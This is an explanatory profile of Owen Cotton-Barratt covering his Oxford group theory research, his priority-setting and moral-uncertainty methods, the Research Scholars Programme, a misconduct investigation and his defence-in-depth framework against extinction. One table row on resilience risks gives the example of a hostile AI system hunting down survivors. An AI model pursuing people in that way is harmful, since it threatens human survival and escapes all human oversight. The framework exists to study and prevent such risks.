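# Owen Cotton-Barratt: from Oxford mathematics to existential-risk research and macrostrategy

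## Who is Owen Cotton-Barratt, and how did a mathematician come to work on existential risk?

Owen Cotton-Barratt is a British mathematician who works on long-term risks to humanity, methods for choosing between ways of doing good, and how society should handle advanced AI. He trained as a group theorist at Oxford, then spent most of a decade in the city at the Centre for Effective Altruism and the university's Future of Humanity Institute. His profile from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, lists his current occupation as research consultant.

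Four terms recur in his work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Macrostrategy is research into how present actions affect the very long-run future, and therefore what to prioritise now. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good for others. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

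Cotton-Barratt helped refine the concept of existential risk. Anders Sandberg, a long-serving researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote its history when it closed. In that history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) credits Cotton-Barratt and the philosopher Toby Ord with a 2015 report that extended the concept beyond extinction and tied it to the expected value of the future. Their definition also allowed for an opposite, "existential hope", the possibility that the future turns out better than expected.

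### Group theory at Oxford and Southampton

Cotton-Barratt received his DPhil, Oxford's name for a doctorate, in 2012. His Mathematics Genealogy Project entry, *Owen Matthew Cotton-Barratt*, lists his thesis as *Geometric and Profinite Properties of Groups* and his supervisor as Martin Bridson.

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube or the shifts of an endless wallpaper pattern. Infinite groups are hard to survey directly, so mathematicians study their finite quotients, which are the finite groups that result from treating some elements as equal in a way that respects the rule for combining them. The simplest example is whole numbers under addition. On a twelve-hour clock, 3 and 15 are the same, so the infinitely many numbers reduce to twelve positions. Any single clock loses information, but any two different numbers have different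 positions on a large enough clock. Mathematicians call a group residually finite if every element except the identity remains distinct from the identity in at least one finite quotient.

Mathematicians have long asked how much of an infinite group can be recovered from all its finite quotients. *Chasing finite shadows of infinite groups through geometry* (2025), a set of lecture notes, traces the question's recent revival to geometry and low-dimensional topology. Group theorists combine the finite quotients into one object, the profinite completion. Each of its elements is a consistent choice of one element from every quotient. Two groups with the same completion cannot be distinguished by their finite quotients. A property is called "profinite" if such groups always share it, and much of the work in the area is finding out which properties are profinite.

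Cotton-Barratt's first result, with Henry Wilton, concerned conjugacy. Two elements *x* and *z* of a group are conjugate if *z* = *yxy*⁻¹ for some *y* in the group. Roughly, they are the same move seen from two standpoints. A group is conjugacy separable if, whenever two elements are not conjugate, their images are also not conjugate in some finite quotient. If such a group has a finite description, one can decide whether two elements are conjugate by running two searches side by side, one for a *y* that satisfies the equation and the other for a finite quotient in which the images are not conjugate. One of the searches must eventually succeed.

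In *Conjugacy separability of 1-acylindrical graphs of free groups*, Cotton-Barratt and Wilton (2009) proved that a large class of groups is conjugacy separable. One builds these groups by gluing together finitely many free groups (groups whose generators obey no relations) along finitely generated subgroups, under a condition that stops neighbouring gluings from overlapping. The theorem answered a question of Bridson's by showing that the Rips construction can be made to produce conjugacy separable groups. This construction is an algorithm that turns any finitely presented group into a geometrically well-behaved "hyperbolic" one, which often inherits the oddities of the first.

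They used this to build a counterexample consisting of two finitely presented, residually finite groups, one inside the other, with the same profinite completion. The larger group is conjugacy separable, so the double search can decide whether any two of its elements are conjugate. No algorithm can do this for every pair of elements in the smaller group. A group's finite quotients therefore do not determine whether it is conjugacy separable, or even whether its conjugacy problem is solvable.

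In the second paper, *Detecting ends of residually finite groups in profinite completions*, which came out of his thesis, Cotton-Barratt (2012) asked whether a group's finite quotients determine its number of ends, roughly the number of separate ways to go off to infinity inside it. A group can have only zero, one, two or infinitely many ends. A finite group has none, the grid of pairs of whole numbers has one, the line of whole numbers has two, and a free group on two generators, which branches like an endless tree, has infinitely many.

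He showed that the information passes downwards, from a group to certain of its subgroups. Suppose that *H* sits inside *G*, that both are finitely generated and residually finite, and that *H* already fills every finite quotient of *G*. Then whenever *G* has two ends, *H* has two as well, and whenever *G* has infinitely many, so does *H*. The main step of the proof goes as follows:

1. By a theorem of John Stallings, a group with more than one end splits into simpler pieces over a finite subgroup, and such a splitting makes *G* act on a tree.
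2. Because the subgroup is finite, this tree embeds in a corresponding "profinite tree" on which the completion of *G* acts.
3. *H* acts on the tree too. It cannot hold any vertex fixed, because the whole completion of *G* would then hold that vertex fixed, which is impossible.
4. So *H* also splits over a finite subgroup, and by Stallings's theorem it has more than one end.

The reverse inference fails if one looks only at quotients whose size is a power of some prime, because a one-ended group can share all of these with a free subgroup that has infinitely many ends. Cotton-Barratt said in the introduction that he could not establish whether the full set of finite quotients fixes the number of ends. He also proved that at least one of two statements must hold, without knowing which. Either some hyperbolic group is not residually finite, which would have resolved a well-known open problem,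 or finite quotients fail to detect two further properties, known as (T) and (FA).

By August 2013, when the journal version appeared online, Cotton-Barratt (2013) gave his address as the University of Southampton. *Owen Cotton-Barratt*, a short biography on an effective altruism website, lists his post there as a research fellowship.

### From mathematics to the Future of Humanity Institute

Cotton-Barratt began to change fields while he was still finishing his doctorate. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows him at an institute seminar in May 2012, two months after the date on the thesis paper, in a discussion of how to analyse the limits of technological progress. Ord was there, along with the physicist David Deutsch and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded the institute in 2005. In *AMA*, a written question-and-answer session eight years later, Cotton-Barratt (2020) said he had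 spent "the better part of a decade" thinking about effective altruist and longtermist strategy, which is consistent with a start around 2012.

The institute was an unusual part of a philosophy faculty, because Bostrom planned for it to bring together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on questions about humanity's future that belonged to no established discipline. As Sandberg tells it, they looked for neglected topics, tried to show that progress on them was possible, and handed them on once a field had formed. The institute had few staff and far more questions than they could study, so how to set priorities was one of the first subjects they discussed. Cotton-Barratt came to work on this subject too. His biography describes his interests as methodological, centred on how to compare different actions and on the long-term effects of what people do today.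 A newcomer could contribute to that work without first mastering an empirical science, which is probably a good part of why a pure mathematician could be useful so soon.

His main post in the mid-2010s was at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes the movement's ideas. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt*, lists him as director of research there, with a second affiliation at the Future of Humanity Institute. Kumar wrote the profile for the Future of Life Institute, a separate non-profit that funds work on AI safety. It includes a recommended grant of $119,670 for Cotton-Barratt's project on which kinds of AI safety work matter most, given that nobody knows when or in what form very capable systems will arrive.

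The Global Priorities Project was a collaboration between the two Oxford organisations that analysed how governments should set priorities and deal with unprecedented technological risks. Its workshop with Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs led to a 2017 report on the diplomacy and governance of existential risk, which Cotton-Barratt wrote with five others. He was also one of eight members of the institute invited to present to the UK parliament. His policy briefs from these years are part of his work on preventing extinction.

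By April 2018 he was a research fellow at the institute, according to *Owen Cotton-Barratt on why daring scientists should have to get liability insurance* (Harris, 2018). His closest collaborators also worked there. He co-authored work with Ord on the definition of existential risk, and a 2020 paper with Sandberg and Max Daniel on how successive layers of defence can prevent human extinction.

### The Research Scholars Programme

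Daniel had come to the institute through the Research Scholars Programme, which started in 2018 with Cotton-Barratt as its head. Sandberg recalls that whenever the institute advertised jobs, many candidates seemed too attached to a narrow topic and too little interested in connecting their research with other people's. The programme was a response to this. It gave junior researchers, or people who might become researchers, two years at the institute to explore widely or study one subject in depth.

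For Cotton-Barratt it meant doing less research of his own. He explained in 2020 that his earlier mentoring had produced good results and that the field had too few mentors. He thought he was good at quickly understanding other people's projects and at keeping in mind why a piece of work was worth doing.

He wanted the programme to develop the skill of working out what to do "amongst the innumerable possibilities", which is not quite the same as research. He said the movement lacked people who were decent at this. He agreed with a questioner that it meant choosing between strategies and interventions more than making an organisation's everyday decisions, though he thought that someone who understands the reasons for an intervention will also carry it out better. When asked about several time horizons, he said the programme was mainly for the one of about forty years, with fifteen years as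 a significant second target.

He acknowledged that the programme had begun without a worked-out theory of how it would do good. He had been fairly sure that something valuable could come of it and had wanted to try it and see. He also defended leaving such theories partly unwritten, because the version people can put into words is often cruder than the judgement behind it, and a group that follows the written version may do worse. He conceded that an unwritten theory is harder for outsiders to criticise and that its holders find it harder to notice their own mistakes. He suspected that he leaned too far towards leaving theories unwritten.

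In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and his fellow managers were recording where scholars went next, and asking them how useful the programme had been and what they would otherwise have done. They compared the answers with the careers of people who had narrowly missed joining. They also looked at whether the scholars' work was directly useful, and formed their own impressions of whether they had helped the scholars. The comparison with near-misses is the most informative, since it comes closest to showing what would have happened without the programme. But the numbers were small, and he had no plans to publish any of the data, to protect the scholars' privacy.

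Cotton-Barratt said the programme's failure would be hard to see from outside, because the scholars would still be doing fairly good things. Only a closer look would suggest that they might have done more had they never joined. This might happen because ordinary academic pressure is surprisingly good for motivation, or because the programme fosters too inward-looking a community. He said success would be a stream of major new projects led by former scholars. He also accepted that biosecurity employers' concern for formal degrees counted against the programme, but noted that people could join it before or after a doctorate.

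What is public about the results is mostly a list of first destinations. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* covers the first ten to leave, of whom eight made their plans known. Three took posts inside the institute:

- Cassidy Nelson continued as acting co-lead of its biotechnology team.
- Chris van Merwijk joined its AI safety team.
- Daniel became project manager of the programme itself.

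Ondrej Bajgar had an offer to start an Oxford doctorate affiliated with the institute, and Carina Prunkl took a fellowship at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI. Ozzie Gooen, who won a $200,000 grant to run a new organisation called the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, comes closest to Cotton-Barratt's picture of success. These are respectable outcomes, and an institute that trains people may well want to keep some of them, but three of eight staying at the institute does little to ease the worry about inwardness. A list of destinations also doesn't show what the same people would have done elsewhere.

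The programme did not last long enough for a better test. Cotton-Barratt was still inviting applications in September 2020, but that year the Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg blames the freeze for the loss of lead researchers and most of the junior cohort, and says those who left went on to build an impressive network of new non-profits. He warns that his history is not unbiased, and it does not include the faculty's side. The dates are not in doubt. The institute stated that the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and that the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Cotton-Barratt had already left by early 2022.

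### Resignation from Effective Ventures UK

In 2020 Cotton-Barratt had also joined the board of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. He resigned on 11 February 2023 after reports of sexual misconduct, according to a statement that month by the other trustees, including Zabel and Beckstead. The charity and its American counterpart commissioned an investigation led by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills. In 2024 the EV US Board and EV UK Board unanimously concluded that his actions were sexual misconduct and had caused substantial harm, which he should at least partly have foreseen. They barred him from membership of their coworking spaces, but he could still attend a meeting there at a member's invitation and post on the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site. According to comments beneath the boards' statement, the ban was for two years.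 Cotton-Barratt replied that he deeply regretted his actions, "which were wrong and harmful", and that he would abide by the restrictions. He questioned the finding, reproduced in *EV investigation into Owen and Community Health*, that in at least one case he continued unwanted attempts at contact after a request to stop, and told the boards that it confused him.

### Present work, and what mathematics gave him

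Since then he has worked mainly as a writer and consultant on AI. From October 2024 he published a series of essays on AI strategy in his newsletter, *Strange Cities*, several of them with Raymond Douglas. Forethought lists nine articles by him between March 2025 and April 2026, seven of them with Lizka Vaintrob. Most are about AI tools that could help people reason and coordinate better. Another co-author is Rose Hadshar, who published a post of scholars' views on the Research Scholars Programme in 2020.

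In the 2020 session, a questioner asked Cotton-Barratt what his background in pure mathematics had given him. He first named framing, which meant turning a subject over in his head until he found the simplest way to understand it. He was also willing to make up theory, but said it "has to actually explain the things we want to know about". He thought this was most useful in fields that still lack a satisfactory way of describing their subject. He also named the habit of tracking how well supported each claim is and how the claims bear on one another, which matters most when reasoning well beyond what one can easily check.

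He could not tell how far his training had given him these habits and how far he had gone into mathematics because he already had them, though he suspected some of both. The early papers at least show the second habit in use. A careful author writes an either/or theorem when the evidence establishes that one of two things is true but not which, and the paper on ends marks where its proofs stop. Direct applications of mathematics were fewer, but he named his work on moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral theory is right) and his theory of logarithmic returns, a rule of thumb for judging the value of further effort on a problem of unknown difficulty.

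He told another questioner that his favourite theorem was the result that every finitely presented group is the fundamental group of some compact four-dimensional manifold. A fundamental group records the different ways of travelling round a loop in a space, so the theorem means that any group describable with finitely many generators and rules has a matching four-dimensional shape. He liked it because it connects two classes of object so broad that it is hard at first to see how anyone would begin a proof, and because it has several short, geometric proofs.

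## How should one choose when both the facts and the values are uncertain?

People choosing which problem to work on often cannot estimate, even to within a factor of ten, how much work a solution would take. They may also be unsure which moral theory to judge the results by. Cotton-Barratt has written about both kinds of uncertainty. In each case he looks for a default rule that people can use when they know very little, and then for the situations in which it leads to bad choices.

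### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt's Global Priorities Project essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a way to estimate the chances of success on problems like building an economical fusion reactor, where even the order of magnitude of the cost is in doubt. Giving a laptop to every child would also be hard, but one could estimate the cost fairly well.

Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, *D*. People solve it once they have spent *D* units of work on it, and get nothing before that. They do not know *D*, and in the cases that interest him they would put no more than about 30% probability on its falling within any particular tenfold range. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step has the same width, their beliefs form a broad, smooth curve. He replaces the curve with a flat box that runs from the lowest plausible difficulty,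 *x*, to the highest, *y*. The chance that *z* units of work will be enough is then the share of the box that lies below *z*:

chance of success by *z* = log(*z*/*x*) ÷ log(*y*/*x*)

Every doubling of *z* covers the same distance on the scale and so adds the same chance of success. Under this rule of logarithmic returns, the value of one extra unit of work is proportional to 1/*z*.

Suppose a problem needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, a span of three tenfold steps. Going from 100 years to 200 covers 0.30 of a step, which adds 0.30 ÷ 3, or about 10 percentage points, to the chance of success. Going from 1,000 to 1,100 covers only 0.04 of a step and adds about 1.4 points. These gains do not depend much on the upper limit, which is the hardest thing to guess. If it were a million years, the gain from going from 100 to 200 would fall only from 10 points to 6.

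These are the chances before anyone starts. Failure so far is also evidence, because it rules out the lower difficulties. The next 100 years have about a 15% chance of success after 100 years of failure, and about a 4% chance after 1,000. The less-explored problem is still the better choice, but by a factor of nearly four rather than the seven in the first calculation.

The flat box is an approximation, and it fails when people know something about the structure of the problem. If a task includes 1,000 units of routine work, no smaller effort can succeed. If a slow but certain method would take 100,000 units, much of the probability is concentrated at that figure. In early 2020, raising the budget for a Covid vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing by itself, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people. The rule also assumes that the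 problem has a solution. People usually know something about the structure of a problem they care about, so the rule works best as a first estimate.

In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt extended the rule to whole fields of research. Suppose a field has about as many problems of difficulty 10 to 100 as of difficulty 100 to 1,000, and the harder ones are no more beneficial on average. If researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold step in difficulty takes about ten times as much effort as the one before and brings about the same benefit. He also tried a model in which researchers know nothing about 100 problems and work on them all at once. In that model, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the rule. With 200 problems, spread over a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9. He expected the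 approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field, and he excluded fields in which one discovery dwarfs all the others.

### Choosing a problem, and choosing when to work on it

*Prospecting for Gold*, a 2016 talk, is Cotton-Barratt's best-known introduction to setting priorities. Gold stands for whatever the listener values. He argued that opportunities to do good, like seams of gold, are very unevenly spread, and showed estimates for health programmes in poor countries in which the best were about 10,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. To compare areas of work, he split the value of a little extra effort into three factors:

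- **Scale:** the value of solving one more per cent of the problem.
- **Tractability:** how much more of the problem a given proportional increase in work would solve.
- **Uncrowdedness:** the proportional increase that one extra unit of work represents, which is one divided by the work already under way.

Most effective altruists call the last factor neglectedness, a word he avoided because people also use it to mean that an area deserves more resources. When the terms are multiplied together, they cancel to leave the value of one extra unit of work, so the split is true by definition. The split is useful because people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. Under logarithmic returns, tractability stays constant however much work people have done, and the full effect of crowding appears in the last factor.

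That convenience disappears when returns are not logarithmic. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a huge pile of rubbish in a back garden. Each load costs about the same to haul away, however many have gone before. It therefore makes little difference whether other people are working on the pile, and someone who looked for uncrowded problems would be misled.

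The talk also separates two meanings of "high priority". Climate change might deserve a very large share of the world's total spending and still be a poor choice for the next donor, because so many people already work on it. Cotton-Barratt thought that individuals and small groups should usually consider the value of the next unit of effort, and that societies should often consider how much effort a problem deserves in total.

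In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he applied a model of logarithmic returns on work to risks whose date is unknown. If a risk arrives soon, only people working now can reduce it, so each of them contributes a large share of the total effort. An extra year of work today adds little if the risk arrives late, because many other people will have worked on it by then. Early scenarios therefore deserve more attention than their probability alone would suggest.

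As an example, he compared safety work aimed at AI of roughly human ability arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival in the 50 years after that. He asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three ratios. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late, and that the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as one on the late problem.

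A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work, so that a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later. The early problem then loses its advantage from having less time. The comparison depends instead on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much. This gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so in this model work on the late problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the early one.

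Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and drew only a weak conclusion in favour of more work on early arrival. The data could hardly support a strong one, since there were only eight estimates of the first ratio and five of each of the others, and they varied widely. Multiplying the estimates in the first model gives a range from about 0.12, using the lowest, to about 153, using the highest. He acknowledged that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the results.

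The qualitative argument is more robust than the calculation because it assumes only diminishing returns and a larger workforce later. The main counterargument came from Ord, who had argued that early effort should go largely into planning and recruitment because these multiply later work. Cotton-Barratt accepted this, but pointed out that recruitment may take decades to produce results and so does little about a risk that arrives sooner. He also suspected that people avoid preparing for risks that might come soon because they don't want to look foolish, which he thought was a bad reason. If a risk has a 1% chance of coming soon, then 99 times in 100 those who prepared for it will look as if they wasted their time. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later modelled the same question for funders and concluded that they should probably be spending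 more now.

### Giving moral theories an equal say

All of these methods require a figure for how valuable a solution would be, and moral theories disagree about that. The most popular way to act under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given moral theory. One multiplies this by one's credence, or degree of belief, in the theory, adds up the results across theories, and picks the option with the highest total.

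The theories are hard to weigh against each other because they have no common unit. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarianism ranks them by wellbeing per person. A policy that halved average wellbeing and quadrupled the population would be better according to total utilitarianism and worse according to average utilitarianism, but neither theory determines how strong its verdict is relative to the other's. An arbitrary choice of unit can therefore decide which theory prevails without anyone noticing. For example, if one assumes that the two theories agree about the value of worlds with a single inhabitant, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real decision about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false.

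With Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt proposed a statistical remedy. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, rescale each theory's scores so that they all have the same variance, a standard measure of spread, and only then weight them by credence. If theory *i* has credence *pᵢ* and gives option *a* the score *uᵢ*(*a*), and its scores have mean *μᵢ* and standard deviation *σᵢ* (the square root of the variance), then one picks the option with the highest value of

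Σ *pᵢ* × (*uᵢ*(*a*) − *μᵢ*) ÷ *σᵢ*

Subtracting the mean is only for convenience and never changes the choice. The table applies the formula to three options and two theories, whose standard deviations are about 0.82 and 40.8.

| | Theory A (60% credence) | Theory B (40% credence) | Raw weighted total | Normalised weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 100 | 40 | −0.24 |
| Option 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.49 |
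| Option 3 | 2 | 50 | 21.2 | 0.73 |

Raw weighting picks option 1, which scores highest under theory B, because B's numbers are larger. But their size may reflect only the choice of unit. Multiplying all of A's scores by 100 would not change how the options compare under A, yet raw weighting would then pick option 3. Normalisation picks option 3 whatever the units. Option 3 is best under A and halfway up B's scale, and normalisation picks it whenever credence in A is above one third.

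An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows why one might equalise the variance rather than use the simpler method of equalising the gap between the best and worst options. Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose upper and lower limits on value are very far apart, and 1% in an absolutist theory that sorts every act into permitted or forbidden. If the two gaps are equal, telling a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie should then refuse to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were only 0.000001%.

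They also give two formal arguments meant to capture the idea that theories with equal credence should have "equal say". The first is geometric and treats a theory's scores for *n* options as the coordinates of a point in *n*-dimensional space. A theory that scores all options alike has no influence on the choice, so a theory's distance from the nearest such theory can measure its influence. With ordinary distance, making these distances equal is the same as making the variances equal. The second argument, which borrows from the study of voting, requires that a tiny increase in any theory's credence improve the expected result by the same amount, measured by that theory's scores. They prove that only variance normalisation achieves this consistently.

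Neither proof is enough on its own to justify using variance. Defining distance differently leads to a different measure of spread, and so does counting only how often a theory changes the decision, not how much it matters. The three philosophers defend variance as the only measure that both arguments support, when each argument takes the form they consider most natural. Another collaborator was less satisfied, and wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed" to find a clearly best method.

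A deeper objection is that fairness is owed to people, and giving a theory too little influence wrongs no one. Some theories may imply that more is at stake than others do. MacAskill and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether giving theories equal say has any bearing on how the theories really compare. They defend it on the weaker grounds that it prevents a very improbable theory with enormous stakes from deciding everything, and that people need some common scale if no true one exists.

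The table normalises across the three options available, but doing this afresh for each decision can produce cycles, in which one should choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. It also makes every decision equally important on every theory, so that telling a lie matters no more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian. MacAskill and colleagues therefore prefer to normalise across all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each one was at the outset. They admit that hardly anyone could calculate this, which greatly limits the method's use to someone who wants help with a decision. They reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that a usable procedure is a separate question.

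### Bargaining between moral theories

A different approach is to do without a common scale. The idea of applying bargaining theory to moral uncertainty in this way was Cotton-Barratt's, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves led most of the investigation and wrote the paper. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), they treat moral theories as if they were parties to a negotiation and apply a solution that the mathematician John Nash devised for bargaining between people. One picks the option, or lottery over options, that maximises

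Π (*uᵢ*(*a*) − *dᵢ*)^*pᵢ*

The symbol Π means that the terms are multiplied together. Each term is the amount by which an option improves on a fallback, *dᵢ*, according to one theory, raised to the power of the credence in that theory. Changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's product by the same number, so the ranking stays the same and we don't need to compare the theories with each other.

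The fallback is called the disagreement point. When people bargain, it is what happens if talks break down. Moral theories don't negotiate, so nothing determines their disagreement point, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates. These include the worst available result on each theory, the result of following a theory picked at random (with probabilities equal to one's credences), and the result of doing nothing. The choice can change the Nash solution. In the example above, the solution is option 3 if the fallback is the worst score on each theory, which is zero in both cases. If the fallback is worth 50 on theory B, option 3 is no better than the fallback on that theory, and the solution becomes a lottery with a 60% chance of option 3 and a 40% chance of option 1.

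Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find two faults in the Nash solution that maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids. One is that its advice depends on how people group their decisions. Suppose Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which implies that the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, which implies that the killing does. If she considers the two choices separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. If she considers them together, it is to let the two die and fund work on extinction, which follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. Nobody can consider all of life's choices together, so a method whose advice depends on the grouping is hard to use.

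The other fault is that the Nash solution seems to recommend splitting money between causes for a reason that people who want to split do not share. James is torn between a theory that favours giving to the poor and one that favours giving to animals. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash solution can recommend this where maximising expected choiceworthiness would send it all to one cause. But when value rises in proportion to spending, the Nash solution rates splitting the money and tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum as equally good, since both have the same expected value on each theory. People who want to split would probably be less happy with the coin.

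Adding a bad option can distort both variance normalisation and the bargaining approach. A grant-maker with equal credence in humans-only and all-species utilitarianism considers cash transfers, vegan leafleting and the eradication of a disease that mostly affects humans. With the paper's scores, variance normalisation picks eradication. If a fourth proposal is added, for cruel and useless experiments on rats, it picks cash transfers instead, because the proposal's very low score on the all-species theory shrinks the normalised differences between the other three options on that theory. In the bargaining approach, a bad option can change the result by moving the disagreement point. The remedy for both is to exclude any option that is worse than some alternative on one theory and no better on the other.

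The best argument for bargaining is that it better resists fanaticism, where a theory one hardly believes determines the choice because it implies enormous stakes. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness might have to devote nearly everything to them, even if almost certain that insects feel nothing. The Nash solution is less prone to this, though it gives the same result with some disagreement points. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are not sure that fanaticism is always a mistake. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. By the time *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* appeared in a journal in 2024, they called the comparison with that version an open question in the abstract.

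Critics have mostly tried to defend bargaining. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explored a version in which each theory's imaginary representative receives a share of one's actual resources proportional to one's credence in that theory, then trades with the others. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, developed a fuller account from the same intuition. They imagine a donor torn between a theory that favours creating more people and one that opposes it. If the donor split the money between fertility treatment and contraception, the effects would cancel out, so the representatives would do better to agree on malaria nets, which both theories rate as second best.

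Kaczmarek and colleagues also question the usual argument for maximising expected choiceworthiness, which is that people should treat moral uncertainty just as they treat uncertainty about facts. They point out that a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but rival moral theories have no such shared measure. The objection has some force, because variance normalisation supplies a shared measure only by adding a principle of equal say that ordinary decision theory does not need. But their claim that no earlier account supports proportional giving is too strong. The Nash solution already supports it in James's case, if the disagreement point is the worst result on each theory.

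### His own assessment, and the limits of ideal rationality

When someone asked Cotton-Barratt in 2020 for his most valuable research, he suggested the argument about risks that might come unexpectedly soon, the work on logarithmic returns, and two pieces that mainly spread ideas, *Prospecting for Gold* and *How valuable is movement growth?* He did not mention either paper on moral uncertainty. He could not decide between his suggestions, and said that research is hard to value even in retrospect.

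He had the clearest evidence of influence for the argument about timing, because he saw people change what they were doing within a few months. The idea of logarithmic returns had helped his own thinking, but the kind of value he had expected "hasn't really manifested". He wondered whether the logarithm was such an obvious choice that he had added little by proposing it. Quite a few people told him they had got something out of the two popular pieces, though he could not tell what they would have thought without them. He also allowed that some of his policy work might prove more valuable than any of these if someone important took it up.

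In the same session he was asked whether ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, is irrational. An example is preferring to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls rather than one with an unknown mixture. He answered that a fully rational agent would have a single probability for everything and no such preference. But people have limited time and computing power, so for them ambiguity aversion is a very useful heuristic, especially when someone who would profit from their loss may have set up the bet. It can also be sensible to say only that an event has a probability between 10% and 20%. That range is precise enough for many decisions, and when it is not, one can decide whether to refine it.

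He thought it was a common mistake to assume that limited agents should copy ideal ones whenever they can work out what the ideal agent would do. His example was a theorem in economics that, under idealised conditions, the highest earners should pay no tax on their last unit of income. A government might know this and still be unable to calculate the rest of the ideal tax schedule, including the income at which the zero rate should begin. It would then do better to choose a workable schedule without a zero rate, even though it was certain the ideal schedule had one.

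The questioner objected that even a fully rational agent needs starting probabilities, and may have no reason to prefer one set to another. Cotton-Barratt replied that he usually takes those probabilities as given and treats how to choose them as a separate question.

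## How does he think human extinction can be prevented?

Cotton-Barratt's main answer is that a catastrophe must get past three successive lines of defence to cause extinction, and that society should usually strengthen all three. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) begin by observing that unprecedented events happen all the time, and that many are harmful but almost none could wipe out humanity. They wanted to know what makes the few exceptions different.

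### Three lines of defence

They ask three questions about any possible route to extinction: how it starts causing damage, how it reaches a global scale, and how it then reaches everyone. Each question corresponds to a layer of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response stops it from becoming global, and includes preparations made in advance to limit the damage. Resilience allows some people to survive a global catastrophe and eventually recover. Every risk falls into one class under each layer.

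| Layer | Class of risk | How it gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Natural | No human action causes it | A large asteroid hits the Earth |
| | Unseen | A few people cause it, unaware of the danger | A new technology has effects nobody foresaw |
| | Accident | A few people know the danger but intend no harm | An engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory |
| | Malicious | A few people intend harm | Terrorists release an engineered virus |
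| | Latent | Many people cause it, unaware of the danger | Fossil fuels trigger a far worse climate shift than expected |
| | Commons | Many people know the danger and carry on | Countries fail to act together on global warming |
| | Conflict | Many people intend harm | A conventional war escalates |
| Response | Large | The damage is global from the start | An asteroid impact |
| | Leverage | One step multiplies the damage enormously | A few people in a chain of command start a nuclear war |
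| | Cascading | The damage grows in many moderate steps | An epidemic spreads |
| Resilience | Ubiquity | It is everywhere people could live | A deadly toxin fills the atmosphere |
| | Vector | People carry it with them | A lethal disease has a long incubation period |
| | Agency | Someone sets out to reach everybody | A hostile AI system pursues the survivors |
| | Habitat | The environment no longer supports people | Dust from an impact stops crops growing for years |
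| | Capability | Society loses an ability it needs in the long run | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |

The classes matter because they call for different remedies. Suppose a faulty warning system leads a country to launch nuclear weapons by mistake, and everyone starves in the nuclear winter that follows. This is an accident risk that ends as a habitat risk, so more reliable warning systems and food reserves would help. Now suppose a conventional war turns nuclear, the survivors never rebuild, and a disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided later kills them. In this case, the remedies are diplomacy and whatever helps survivors rebuild.

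For cascading risks, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend early detection and plans that people can carry out quickly. The plans must also still be usable during the disaster, so instructions for a power cut should not be only on a computer. Leverage risks leave fewer chances to respond, but blocking a single step can prevent most of the damage.

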